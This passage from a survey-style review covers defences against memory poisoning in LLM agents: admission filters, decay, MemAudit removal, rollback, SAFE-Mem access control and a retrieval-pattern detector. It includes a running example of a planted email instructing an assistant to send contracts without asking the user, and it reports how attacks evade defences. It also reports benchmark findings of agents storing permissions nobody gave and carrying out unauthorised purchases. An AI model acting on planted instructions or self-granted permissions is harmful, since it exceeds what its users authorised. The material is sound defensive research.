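The best threshold, 0.55, removed 17 candidates, only two of them useful. Raising it to 0.70 lost 20 useful entries and cut the useful share of stored entries from 41% to 38%. This is barely above the 36% from storing everything, so at 0.70 the filter discarded useful and useless entries almost indiscriminately.

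The A-MAC experiments did not include poisoning, and the score can admit a plausible false fact. Suppose the five weights are equal and the email about Maria's new address scores 0.9 for utility, 1.0 for confidence, 0.4 for novelty, 1.0 for recency and 0.8 for type. The total is 0.82, well above the threshold. Confidence is high because the entry matches the email, whether or not the email is true. AM-Sentry's scoring formula can admit the same kind of entry.

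A-MAC's rule for conflicts could make the damage worse. When a new entry closely resembles an old one but has different content, A-MAC merges the two and favours the one with the higher score. Maria's real address could score lower than the false one partly because it is older.

### Decay and eviction

Some designs let entries fade with time. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM, which gives each entry a weight:

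w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the entry, η sets how quickly entries fade, and κ sets the shape of the decline. The system archives or deletes an entry when its weight drops below a cutoff. The table uses an invented value, η = 30 days.

| Days since last retrieval | Weight with κ = 1 | Weight with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
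| 21 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

With κ = 2 and a cutoff of 0.2, an unused entry lasts about 38 days. If the false address enters memory on 1 March and the user writes to Maria three weeks later, the entry's weight is still 0.61, so the assistant can retrieve it. Retrieving it resets t to zero and gives the entry another 38 days. If the user writes to Maria every three weeks, the false address would stay in memory indefinitely.

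Shortening η to just under 17 days would push the weight below 0.2 by day 21, but the system would then also discard every true entry that had gone unused for three weeks. Decay depends on time and use, which don't distinguish fresh poison from a fresh fact. It works better against outdated entries and dormant poison whose trigger takes a long time to arrive. The useful memories it is most likely to discard are important facts that seldom come up, such as an allergy.

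SSGM also includes a write gate that rejects new entries if they contradict a protected set of core facts. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a strict gate could reject a genuine change, such as a user moving to a new address. SSGM is a conceptual design, and the paper proposes hypotheses for others to test but reports no experiments.

*MemArchitect* (Suresh Kumar, Ba and Pan, 2026) implements decay by deleting an entry when its estimated retrievability falls below 30%. Each successful use makes the entry last longer. On LoCoMo with Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 27.1% of questions about time correctly, compared with 72.0% for MemOS, which keeps all its logs. It also did worse than MemOS on questions about a single fact (53.2% versus 74.0%), but better on questions that required combining facts or drawing on broader knowledge.

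Suresh Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss on questions about time to the deletion of details mentioned only once, such as a date. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same system scored 95.3% on these questions with a smaller model, Qwen-3B, and they credit the decay policy for that result too. The system also differs from MemOS, which it was compared with, in much more than decay.

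MemArchitect's filter for poisoned entries is only planned, and the system's existing feedback could help such entries persist. The system raises an entry's trust score when the agent's answer appears to use that entry, judging partly by the words the two share. If an agent copied a false address from a poisoned entry into a message, the entry's trust score would therefore rise and the system would keep it longer.

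Eviction, in which a full store drops old entries to make room for new ones, has a similar bias if it removes the least recently used entries, because new poison starts out among the last due for removal. A flood of outside messages could also push out the user's older memories, including the ones that would have contradicted the poison.

### Removing poison after an attack

When an agent does something harmful, its operator may want to find and delete the memory entries responsible. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ranks entries using two tests. The first replays the harmful request without one of the retrieved entries and checks whether the harm disappears. The second looks for entries that contradict others on similar subjects. MemAudit combines the two scores, weighting the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.4, and removes the highest-ranked entries.

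Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against the MINJA attack in a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with no entries removed and after MemAudit cleaned memory stores with different shares of poisoned entries.

| Agent and store | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, before removal | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Questions, 20% poison | 0% | 0% | 0% or 10% |
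| Questions, 25% poison | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Questions, 50% poison | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping, before removal | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| Shopping, 15% poison | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping, 24% poison | 87% | 80% | 87% |
| Shopping, 63% poison | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The paper gives two different figures for DeepSeek with 20% poison, but it clearly shows that removal worked almost perfectly when poison was sparse and failed when it made up about a quarter of the store. For the shopping agent, removal broke down somewhere between 15% and 24% poison.

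Both tests become weaker as poison accumulates. If five poisoned entries support the same action, deleting one leaves four, so the replay shows little improvement. The poisoned entries also agree with one another, so they no longer stand out as contradictions. Even with sparse poison, removal needed both tests, and using only one left attack success at 28–50%. Removal also depended on the weight given to the replay. In question answering on GPT-4o, a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6 left attack success at around 30%.

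MemAudit needs a way to detect harm, though it does not need labels that identify the poisoned entries. In these experiments, the harm score checked for the attacker's intended result, such as the purchase of a particular product. An operator who did not know what the attacker wanted would find harm more difficult to detect, and an attack that nobody noticed would never trigger an audit.

Tan and colleagues did not report how many legitimate entries MemAudit deleted. Their measure of success on the question-answering task requires correct answers to the attacked questions, so the agent must have kept the entries it needed for those. The measure gives little information about what the user lost on other subjects.

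An operator can also ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* tested this with a neutral request that did not identify the poison. On average across its 24 configurations, agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required legitimate memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Results varied widely with the software around the memory store. With A-MEM as the store, OpenClaw did both in 88–93% of cases, depending on the model, and Hermes in 21–49%.

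### Rolling back

Targeted removal deletes only the suspect entries. Rollback, in its simplest form, restores a copy of the store saved before the attack. Tan and colleagues suggest rollback or a general clean-up when poisoned entries have become too dense for targeted removal.

Suppose an assistant stores the false address on 3 March, the user discovers it on 24 March, and the assistant has saved 60 legitimate entries in between. Restoring a copy from 2 March removes the address and everything the assistant derived from it, without anyone having to trace the effects, but it also loses the 60 legitimate entries. Removing only the affected entries would keep the legitimate ones, but it could miss a summary that repeats the address or delete a true entry by mistake. Rollback also requires knowing when the store was last clean, because a copy from 4 March would still contain the false address.

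With a complete log, a system can rebuild some of what rollback loses. SSGM pairs its working memory with a log that nobody can alter, so that the system can replay past events and correct errors. But that log would also contain the attacker's email, and replaying the log through the same write process could store the false address again unless the operator excluded the email.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective form of rollback. The method follows recorded links from a faulty memory to the claims, plans, tool calls, answers and new memories that depended on it. It keeps anything that has independent support and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer.

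The researchers tested it on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Only 42 of these mainly involved poison, and the rest involved outdated entries, entries about the wrong user or faulty summaries. Every method received a list of the faulty memories, so the test did not measure how well the methods could find them. A repair counted as lasting if the agent answered correctly after it and again when the researchers reran the request with the repaired store. The last column combines the two published rates.

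| Repair | Good memories kept | Correct after repair | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the whole store | 0% | 40.7% | 33% |
| Delete the retrieved memories | 78.9% | 34.0% | 19% |
| Method based on MemAudit | 98.0% | 32.0% | 23% |
| Language model decides what to repair | 100% | 77.3% | 68% |
| Selective rollback | 100% | 85.3% | 63% |
| Selective rollback, rerunning nearly every step | 100% | 84.0% | 78% |

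Deleting the bad memory did poorly on its own because the agent had already built its answer on it, and a full reset also destroyed entries that the correct answer needed. Selective rollback corrected the largest number of immediate answers, but letting a language model decide what to repair produced more lasting fixes. Rerunning nearly every step produced the most lasting fixes and required about 24 model calls per case, compared with about 6 for selective rollback. The method based on MemAudit removed only 31% of the faulty memories, but most of the faults were not poison, so this result does not contradict MemAudit's success against sparse poison.

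In 50 further cases, which involved only poisoning and usually several faulty memories, selective rollback corrected 68% of the answers and a full reset corrected 6%.

The main experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up memories that an agent derived from a bad one. The method classified 141 of 143 such memories as independently supported and quarantined none. A single unaffected source counted as support, even if it backed up only part of the memory. The lasting changes to the store therefore came mainly from deleting the memories on the list and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

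Selective rollback also depends on records that many agents do not keep. Munirathinam (2026) proposes *memorywire*, a common format for memory operations, and reports that provenance helped most in recovering a poisoned store in a companion benchmark. By default, memorywire hides deleted entries but keeps them for later audits. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that even a well-documented rollback covers only the consequences that someone has discovered. It recommends that any claim of recovery list what the operator repaired, tested and could not reach.

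In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they reviewed, and they found that even fewer systems can undo effects outside the agent. For example, if an operator restores Maria's real address in the memory store, the attacker will still have the contract.

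## Access control for stored memories

Repairing a memory store cannot undo what an agent has already done, so it is better to stop the agent from acting on a bad entry. Access control does this by limiting who can read and write memory entries and what the agent may do based on them. It fails if the agent's memory is wrong about who permitted what. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found that agents often store permissions nobody gave, even when no attacker is involved.

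### Permissions that nobody gave

In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing system then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The listing does not authorize any purchases, but the model that maintains the agent's memory adds refreshments to the stored permission. When someone requests $6,000 of refreshments, the agent places the order.

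In the experiment, one model, the writer, turns a long workplace history into a memory, and another, the executor, receives that memory and a request, but not the history. A hidden ledger tracks which permissions are actually in force. The benchmark, EAL-Bench, has 132 pairs of requests in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. The two requests in a pair differ in one detail, such as the amount or the date, and only one is authorised. Seven models served as writers and two as executors, and neither executor made a mistake when its memory was correct.

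The memory was either free text or a set of structured records with fields such as vendor and amount. The writer either summarised the whole history at once or updated it in stages, without seeing earlier messages again. The table shows how often the executors carried out requests.

| Memory | Unauthorised, procurement | Unauthorised, cybersecurity | Unauthorised, finance | Authorised, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
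| Free text, written at once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in stages | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 90.2% |
| Records, written at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| Records, updated in stages | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 94.5% |

A single summary of the full history rarely led to an unauthorised action. Most failures came from repeated updating, in which the writer can no longer check the original messages and so carries its mistakes forward.

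Because the records were structured, Cerruti and colleagues could also compare the memory with the ledger before the executor acted. With staged updates, the records wrongly permitted 25.9% of unauthorised requests in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. In a matched test, the executors acted on these false permissions 99.0% of the time. When the researchers substituted a correct memory and changed nothing else, the executors carried out one unauthorised request in 390.

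Agents in the *MemoryDojo* tests ignored most of the poisoned memories they retrieved. The results from EAL-Bench differ partly because it gives the executor the complete memory, so retrieval cannot fail. An executor also has little reason to question a record that looks like a valid permission.

In procurement and finance, most of the writers' errors came from treating a message that repeated an old permission as a change to the current one. In a further test on generated procurement histories, false permissions covered 0.5% of unauthorised requests when no later message repeated the old terms, 17.5% when two did, and 13.4% when four did.

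The agent's own activity had a similar effect. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a log of the agent's actions back into the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with four in a control with neutral notices. In some cases, the log recorded only that the agent had referred a request to a human, but the writer stored the request as approved.

### What more capacity changed

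A memory limit that is too small might force a writer to drop the exact terms of a permission. Cerruti and colleagues tested this explanation in procurement by raising the stated limit from 572 tokens to 8,192, with neither limit enforced. Unauthorised actions fell from 30.0% to 25.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a drop of 9.4 percentage points to no change. Writers exceeded 572 tokens in only 5 of 330 updates. The smaller limit was already twice the length of the largest accurate memory in the calibration set.

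Capacity mattered much more in cybersecurity, where a security officer would replace the whole list of permissions at once. The memory service often rejected the writer's update as too long or malformed, which left the old permissions active. Doubling the limit of 2,646 tokens cut unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 1.6% and raised authorised ones from 87.5% to 98.4%. A higher limit helps when a correct update does not fit, but does little when the writer misreads a message.

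### Filtering whole records

The researchers also tried several ways of keeping false permissions out. The table shows results across all three domains, with structured records and staged updates.

| Change | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| Keep only records whose every source could grant permission | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| Log each change and let a program work out the current permissions | 9.3% | 68.6% |
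| Tell the writer to record only what an approver granted | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history every three stages | 4.9% | 95.2% |

The source filter deletes a valid permission if its record also cites a message from a colleague. As a result, agents in procurement carried out only 12.8% of authorised requests. The filter had no effect in cybersecurity, where the outdated permissions had come from the security officer.

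Rebuilding gave the best results, but the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The timing of the rebuild also mattered. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came last and 48.1% when two more updates followed it. The instruction to the writer helped in procurement and finance but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, where more updates failed.

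### One email under SAFE-Mem

A finer filter could keep the legitimate part of a record and restrict the rest. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a memory system that decides, for each request, whether the agent may use each claim, or single statement.

Suppose the user receives an email with two sentences. One contains a useful fact, that the deadline for Maria's contract has moved to Friday. The other is an instruction for the assistant to send Maria's contracts to a new address from now on, without asking the user.

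SAFE-Mem splits an email into sentences and records the channel they came through. The software that runs the agent supplies this record, so text in the email cannot change it, even if it is written as though it came from the user. A language model then extracts the claims and assigns each to one of five kinds, which are ordered by how much of the agent's behaviour they govern.

| Kind, weakest first | What it governs | Example |
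|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing, because it only reports what a source stated | An email gives Friday as the deadline |
| Attribute | Answers about a person or thing | Maria works in the legal team |
| Preference | Choices made for the user | The user likes dates written DD/MM/YYYY |
| Rule | Every future case that fits a condition | Every contract needs a cover letter |
| Permission | What the agent may do, or whom it may trust | The agent may send contracts without asking |

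Each claim also has an authority label, which records the strongest kind of claim its source can establish. The user's messages can establish any kind up to a permission, while emails, web pages and documents can establish only descriptions. A third label, scope, records whom the authority covers, so that one user's instructions do not apply to another user.

The claim's effective level λ is the lower of its kind κ and its authority α:

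λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

The email's instruction is a permission, but it has only the authority of a description, so SAFE-Mem treats it as a description. It treats the deadline the same way and keeps both claims in the store.

When a request q arrives, a model reads only the request and decides what kind of claim it needs, u(q), and whom it concerns, t(q). The system can retrieve a claim c with scope s(c) only if:

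λ(c) ≥ u(q), and either u(q) = description or t(q) ∈ s(c)

The next table applies this rule to the email, assuming that the model classifies each request correctly.

| Request | Kind needed | What the email can supply |
|---|---|---|
| "What did that email say?" | Description | Both claims, as a report of the email |
| "When is the contract due?" | Description | The new deadline |
| "Where should I send Maria's contract?" | Attribute or higher | Nothing |
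| "Can you send it without checking with me?" | Permission | Nothing |

SAFE-Mem applies the rule before it ranks claims by similarity, so excluded claims do not use up the retrieval budget. If the retrieved claims contradict each other, the one with the highest authority takes precedence. If claims tie for the highest authority, the agent reports the disagreement.

SAFE-Mem also checks tool calls. If the false address still reaches the context, SAFE-Mem blocks the agent from sending the contract there unless the address appears in the user's request or in an entry at attribute level or higher.

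The same rule would hold back a new address that the real Maria sent by email. The user can release the address by asking the assistant to remember it, which raises it to an attribute. The instruction to skip confirmation still remains a description, because the user did not ask the assistant to keep a permission.

A graph links each claim to the sentences it came from, and a claim drawn from several sources takes the lowest authority among them. The same rule applies to the agent's own answers when they are saved to memory. This prevents an answer based on the email from later carrying the user's authority, as the action logs did in EAL-Bench. Only an explicit request from the user to keep something can raise a claim's authority.

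### Results against whole-entry filters

Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with TMA-NM, a filter that withholds every entry derived from outside content. They used the attacks from MPBench but, unlike the original benchmark, counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed the planted memory or acted on it. They defined recall as the share of explicit requests to remember something that the agent later honoured.

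| Model | Attack success: no defence | TMA-NM | SAFE-Mem | Recall: no defence | TMA-NM | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 9.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 9.6% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 83.1% |

TMA-NM blocked slightly more attacks on three of the four models, but it kept the agent from recalling nearly everything users had asked it to remember. These requests usually came with an outside document, so the filter withheld the whole entry. A looser version, which restricts only security-relevant values, kept recall at 76.3% on Qwen3.8-Flash but let 35.3% of attacks succeed.

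On GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem still stored the planted memory in 57.6% of cases, but the memory reached the context for the attacker's intended request in only 2.8%, compared with 55.7% without a defence. Attackers who knew the design forged the user's signature, inserted false requests to remember something, or presented commands as background information, but none of these changes raised attack success by more than 1.4 percentage points.

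The system did less well when a document only suggested something about the user, stating the suggestion as fact in about half of such cases. TMA-NM did so in at most 5.3%.

SAFE-Mem also scored higher on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations. With GPT-5.6-terra it scored 61.3%, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary memory that the other defences used. The gain came from better storage and search of the conversation, not from access control. The access rule lowered the score by 3.6 points, since the same graph without it scored 64.9%. On LongMemEval, SAFE-Mem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 45.2% to 58.2% but lowered it from 39.1% to 33.1% on questions that draw on several sessions.

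### Permissions for users and rules for information

When several users share a memory store, as in ElizaOS, an attacker may be one of them. Li and colleagues tested this with MINJA on a health-records agent. Under SAFE-Mem, the agent still wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but none of that code ran, because the patient identifier came from entries that had no authority over the victim. With the scope check removed, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% under SAFE-Mem. Refusing to run the code may still leave the victim without an answer.

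Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design, controls access to persistent memory that several users and agents share. Lin and colleagues describe it as a graph that links users and agents to the resources they may use and changes as their permissions change. If Maria's colleague leaves a project, the system can stop the colleague's agent from retrieving the project's entries. However, access control does not ensure that entries are true, so an agent with permission to read a false address can still send a contract there.

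Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what it can affect. CaMeL and FIDES apply it to agents by separating the data an agent reads from the steps that control its actions, so untrusted text has limited influence over tool calls. On the day the false email arrives, such a design could stop the address in it from determining where a contract is sent.

Three weeks later, the system gets the address from memory instead of the email. Li and colleagues write that information-flow designs either treat memory as trusted or leave it out of scope. They cite these two designs but do not say which description applies to each. Lin and colleagues likewise list CaMeL among defences that work mostly within a single session. If a system treats its memory as trusted, the stored address no longer carries the restriction that applied to the email. To keep protecting the user, the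 system would have to store the restriction with the address and retrieve both together.

| Design | What it controls | How it treats persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Memory | Which users and agents can reach which resources | As a shared resource with changing access permissions |
| CaMeL and FIDES | How untrusted data can influence an agent's actions | As trusted or out of scope, according to Li and colleagues |
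| SAFE-Mem | Which requests each claim can serve | As a store of claims with kind, authority and scope |

The comparison of CaMeL and FIDES is based on brief descriptions, one of them by researchers who propose a rival system. Access permissions and restrictions on the use of data address different failures, so they could work together.

### Verifiable Memory Governance

In their survey, Lin and colleagues propose Verifiable Memory Governance, a common set of five requirements that such systems must meet at the same time.

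| Requirement | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Write authorization | Authenticate the source of every entry and check that it was allowed to write the entry |
| Provenance visibility | Let an auditor trace every entry to its original sources, through any summaries and merges |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | Return only entries that the person or agent asking may currently see |
| Rollbackability | Restore an earlier memory without undoing later deletions or withdrawn permissions |
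| Verified forgetting | Keep the chance of recovering deleted content below a stated limit |

Verified forgetting is the least familiar of these. Deleting an entry may leave copies in summaries, search indexes or unfinished plans, so the system has to show that the content is hard to recover by any route within the tested boundary. If X is the deleted content and ε the limit, the requirement is:

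P(a probe recovers X after deletion) ≤ ε

Before the test, the evaluator must fix ε, the probes and the parts of the system to search. The evaluator must also confirm that the content was recoverable before deletion, since otherwise failing to find it would not show that deletion removed it. A low result applies only to the probes used, and a better probe might still recover the content.

An agent that remembered nothing would pass several of these tests, so the proposal also requires a minimum score on tasks that depend on memory. This minimum must be chosen in advance and be higher than the agent's score with memory switched off.

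Lin and colleagues report no implementation of the full proposal, but they compared it with the published designs of two existing systems, Mem0 and MemOS. Mem0's paper describes how the system adds, updates and deletes entries but specifies no dedicated protocol for write authorization or rollback. MemOS describes source and version records, access scopes, snapshots and rollback, which a developer could build on. Lin and colleagues did not test whether those features satisfy the requirements, and their survey shares authors with MemOS.

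The proposal includes a useful test of changing permissions. A project assistant stores a confidential setting that a collaborator is allowed to see. The evaluator runs three versions of the same history, in which the collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. The assistant should withhold the setting after access ends and share it again after access returns. This would catch an agent that relies on an outdated refusal or permission.

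### Wrong labels and false facts

SAFE-Mem's rule is strict, but language models supply some of its inputs. Li and colleagues classified 150 requests by hand and compared the results with the models' classifications. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with the researchers on 84.7% of requests and GPT-4o-mini on 68.7%. On the most important distinction, whether a request needs only a description or something more, agreement was 94.0% and 85.3%, respectively.

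The model can mislabel a request in two harmful ways. If it labels a question about the contract deadline as needing an attribute, SAFE-Mem withholds the useful fact. Outside claims can enter the context if it labels a question about credentials as needing only a description. GPT-4o-mini made this second error for 44.1% of the requests in MPBench's credential-harvesting attacks, while GPT-5.6-terra never did. SAFE-Mem still kept attack success at or below 11.3% for every attack goal and model, so a wrong label did not usually lead to a successful attack.

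Correct labels don't protect against a false statement by someone entitled to make it. If the user misreads Maria's address and tells the assistant to remember it, SAFE-Mem stores the mistake with the user's full authority. An attacker can exploit this by persuading the user to endorse an address from an email. Write authorization has the same limit, because it checks only that a source is allowed to write an entry, and a permitted source can be wrong.

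Checking the content of stored entries does not catch every false one. Lin and colleagues summarise a study by Karunanidhi in which plain false assertions evaded the content screening it tested. Penalising untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude legitimate evidence, and it would not stop a plausible falsehood from a trusted user.

### Provenance lost in summaries

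Any summary or merge can lose the link between a claim and its source. MemLineage, another provenance system covered by Lin and colleagues, guarantees tracking of untrusted influence only while the recorded links between entries stay above a set strength, so a rewrite that weakens a crucial link could remove the protection. Summaries can also change how certain a claim sounds. In tests the survey describes, personal agents sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it.

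A system can avoid losing the links between summaries and their sources by recording every source available to the summarising model, but broad summaries then depend on many sources. The survey reports figures for LinEra, which makes an entry unreadable when someone deletes any of its recorded sources. Deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of derived memories with whole-session summaries and 3.8% with four-turn summaries. A question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries.

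The same problem would affect authority labels. If one summary combined a user's instructions with a stranger's email, the whole summary would be treated as a description under SAFE-Mem's lowest-authority rule, and the user's instructions would no longer count as instructions. SAFE-Mem avoids some of this loss by extracting a user's requests to remember something from the user's sentences alone.

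### A detector that watches retrieval

Even a complete record of where information came from does not show whether an action was legitimate. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that searches an agent's log of tool calls for a pattern in which the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends information out. When the attacker's content was available only through a logged retrieval, this pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks examined.

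The same behavior also appeared in ordinary work, such as when an assistant looks up Maria's address before emailing her. Across 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks and the detector catches all of them. At the lowest false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 2,445 harmless sessions, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Leong puts this share at no more than 3.85% for the same 1% attack rate.

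The detector still raised many false alarms when combined with a check on the recipient. In one test, a rule against unfamiliar outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails, and combining that rule with the retrieval pattern still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the preprint recommended using the pattern as a first filter before checking the recipient, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

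The pattern also disappears when software adds memories to the context automatically, because the agent makes no tool call to retrieve them. Developers can log these automatic retrievals with existing monitoring tools to show where the information came from. But the log would look the same whether the user had approved Maria's address or an attacker had planted it, unless it also recorded what the agent was allowed to use each entry for.
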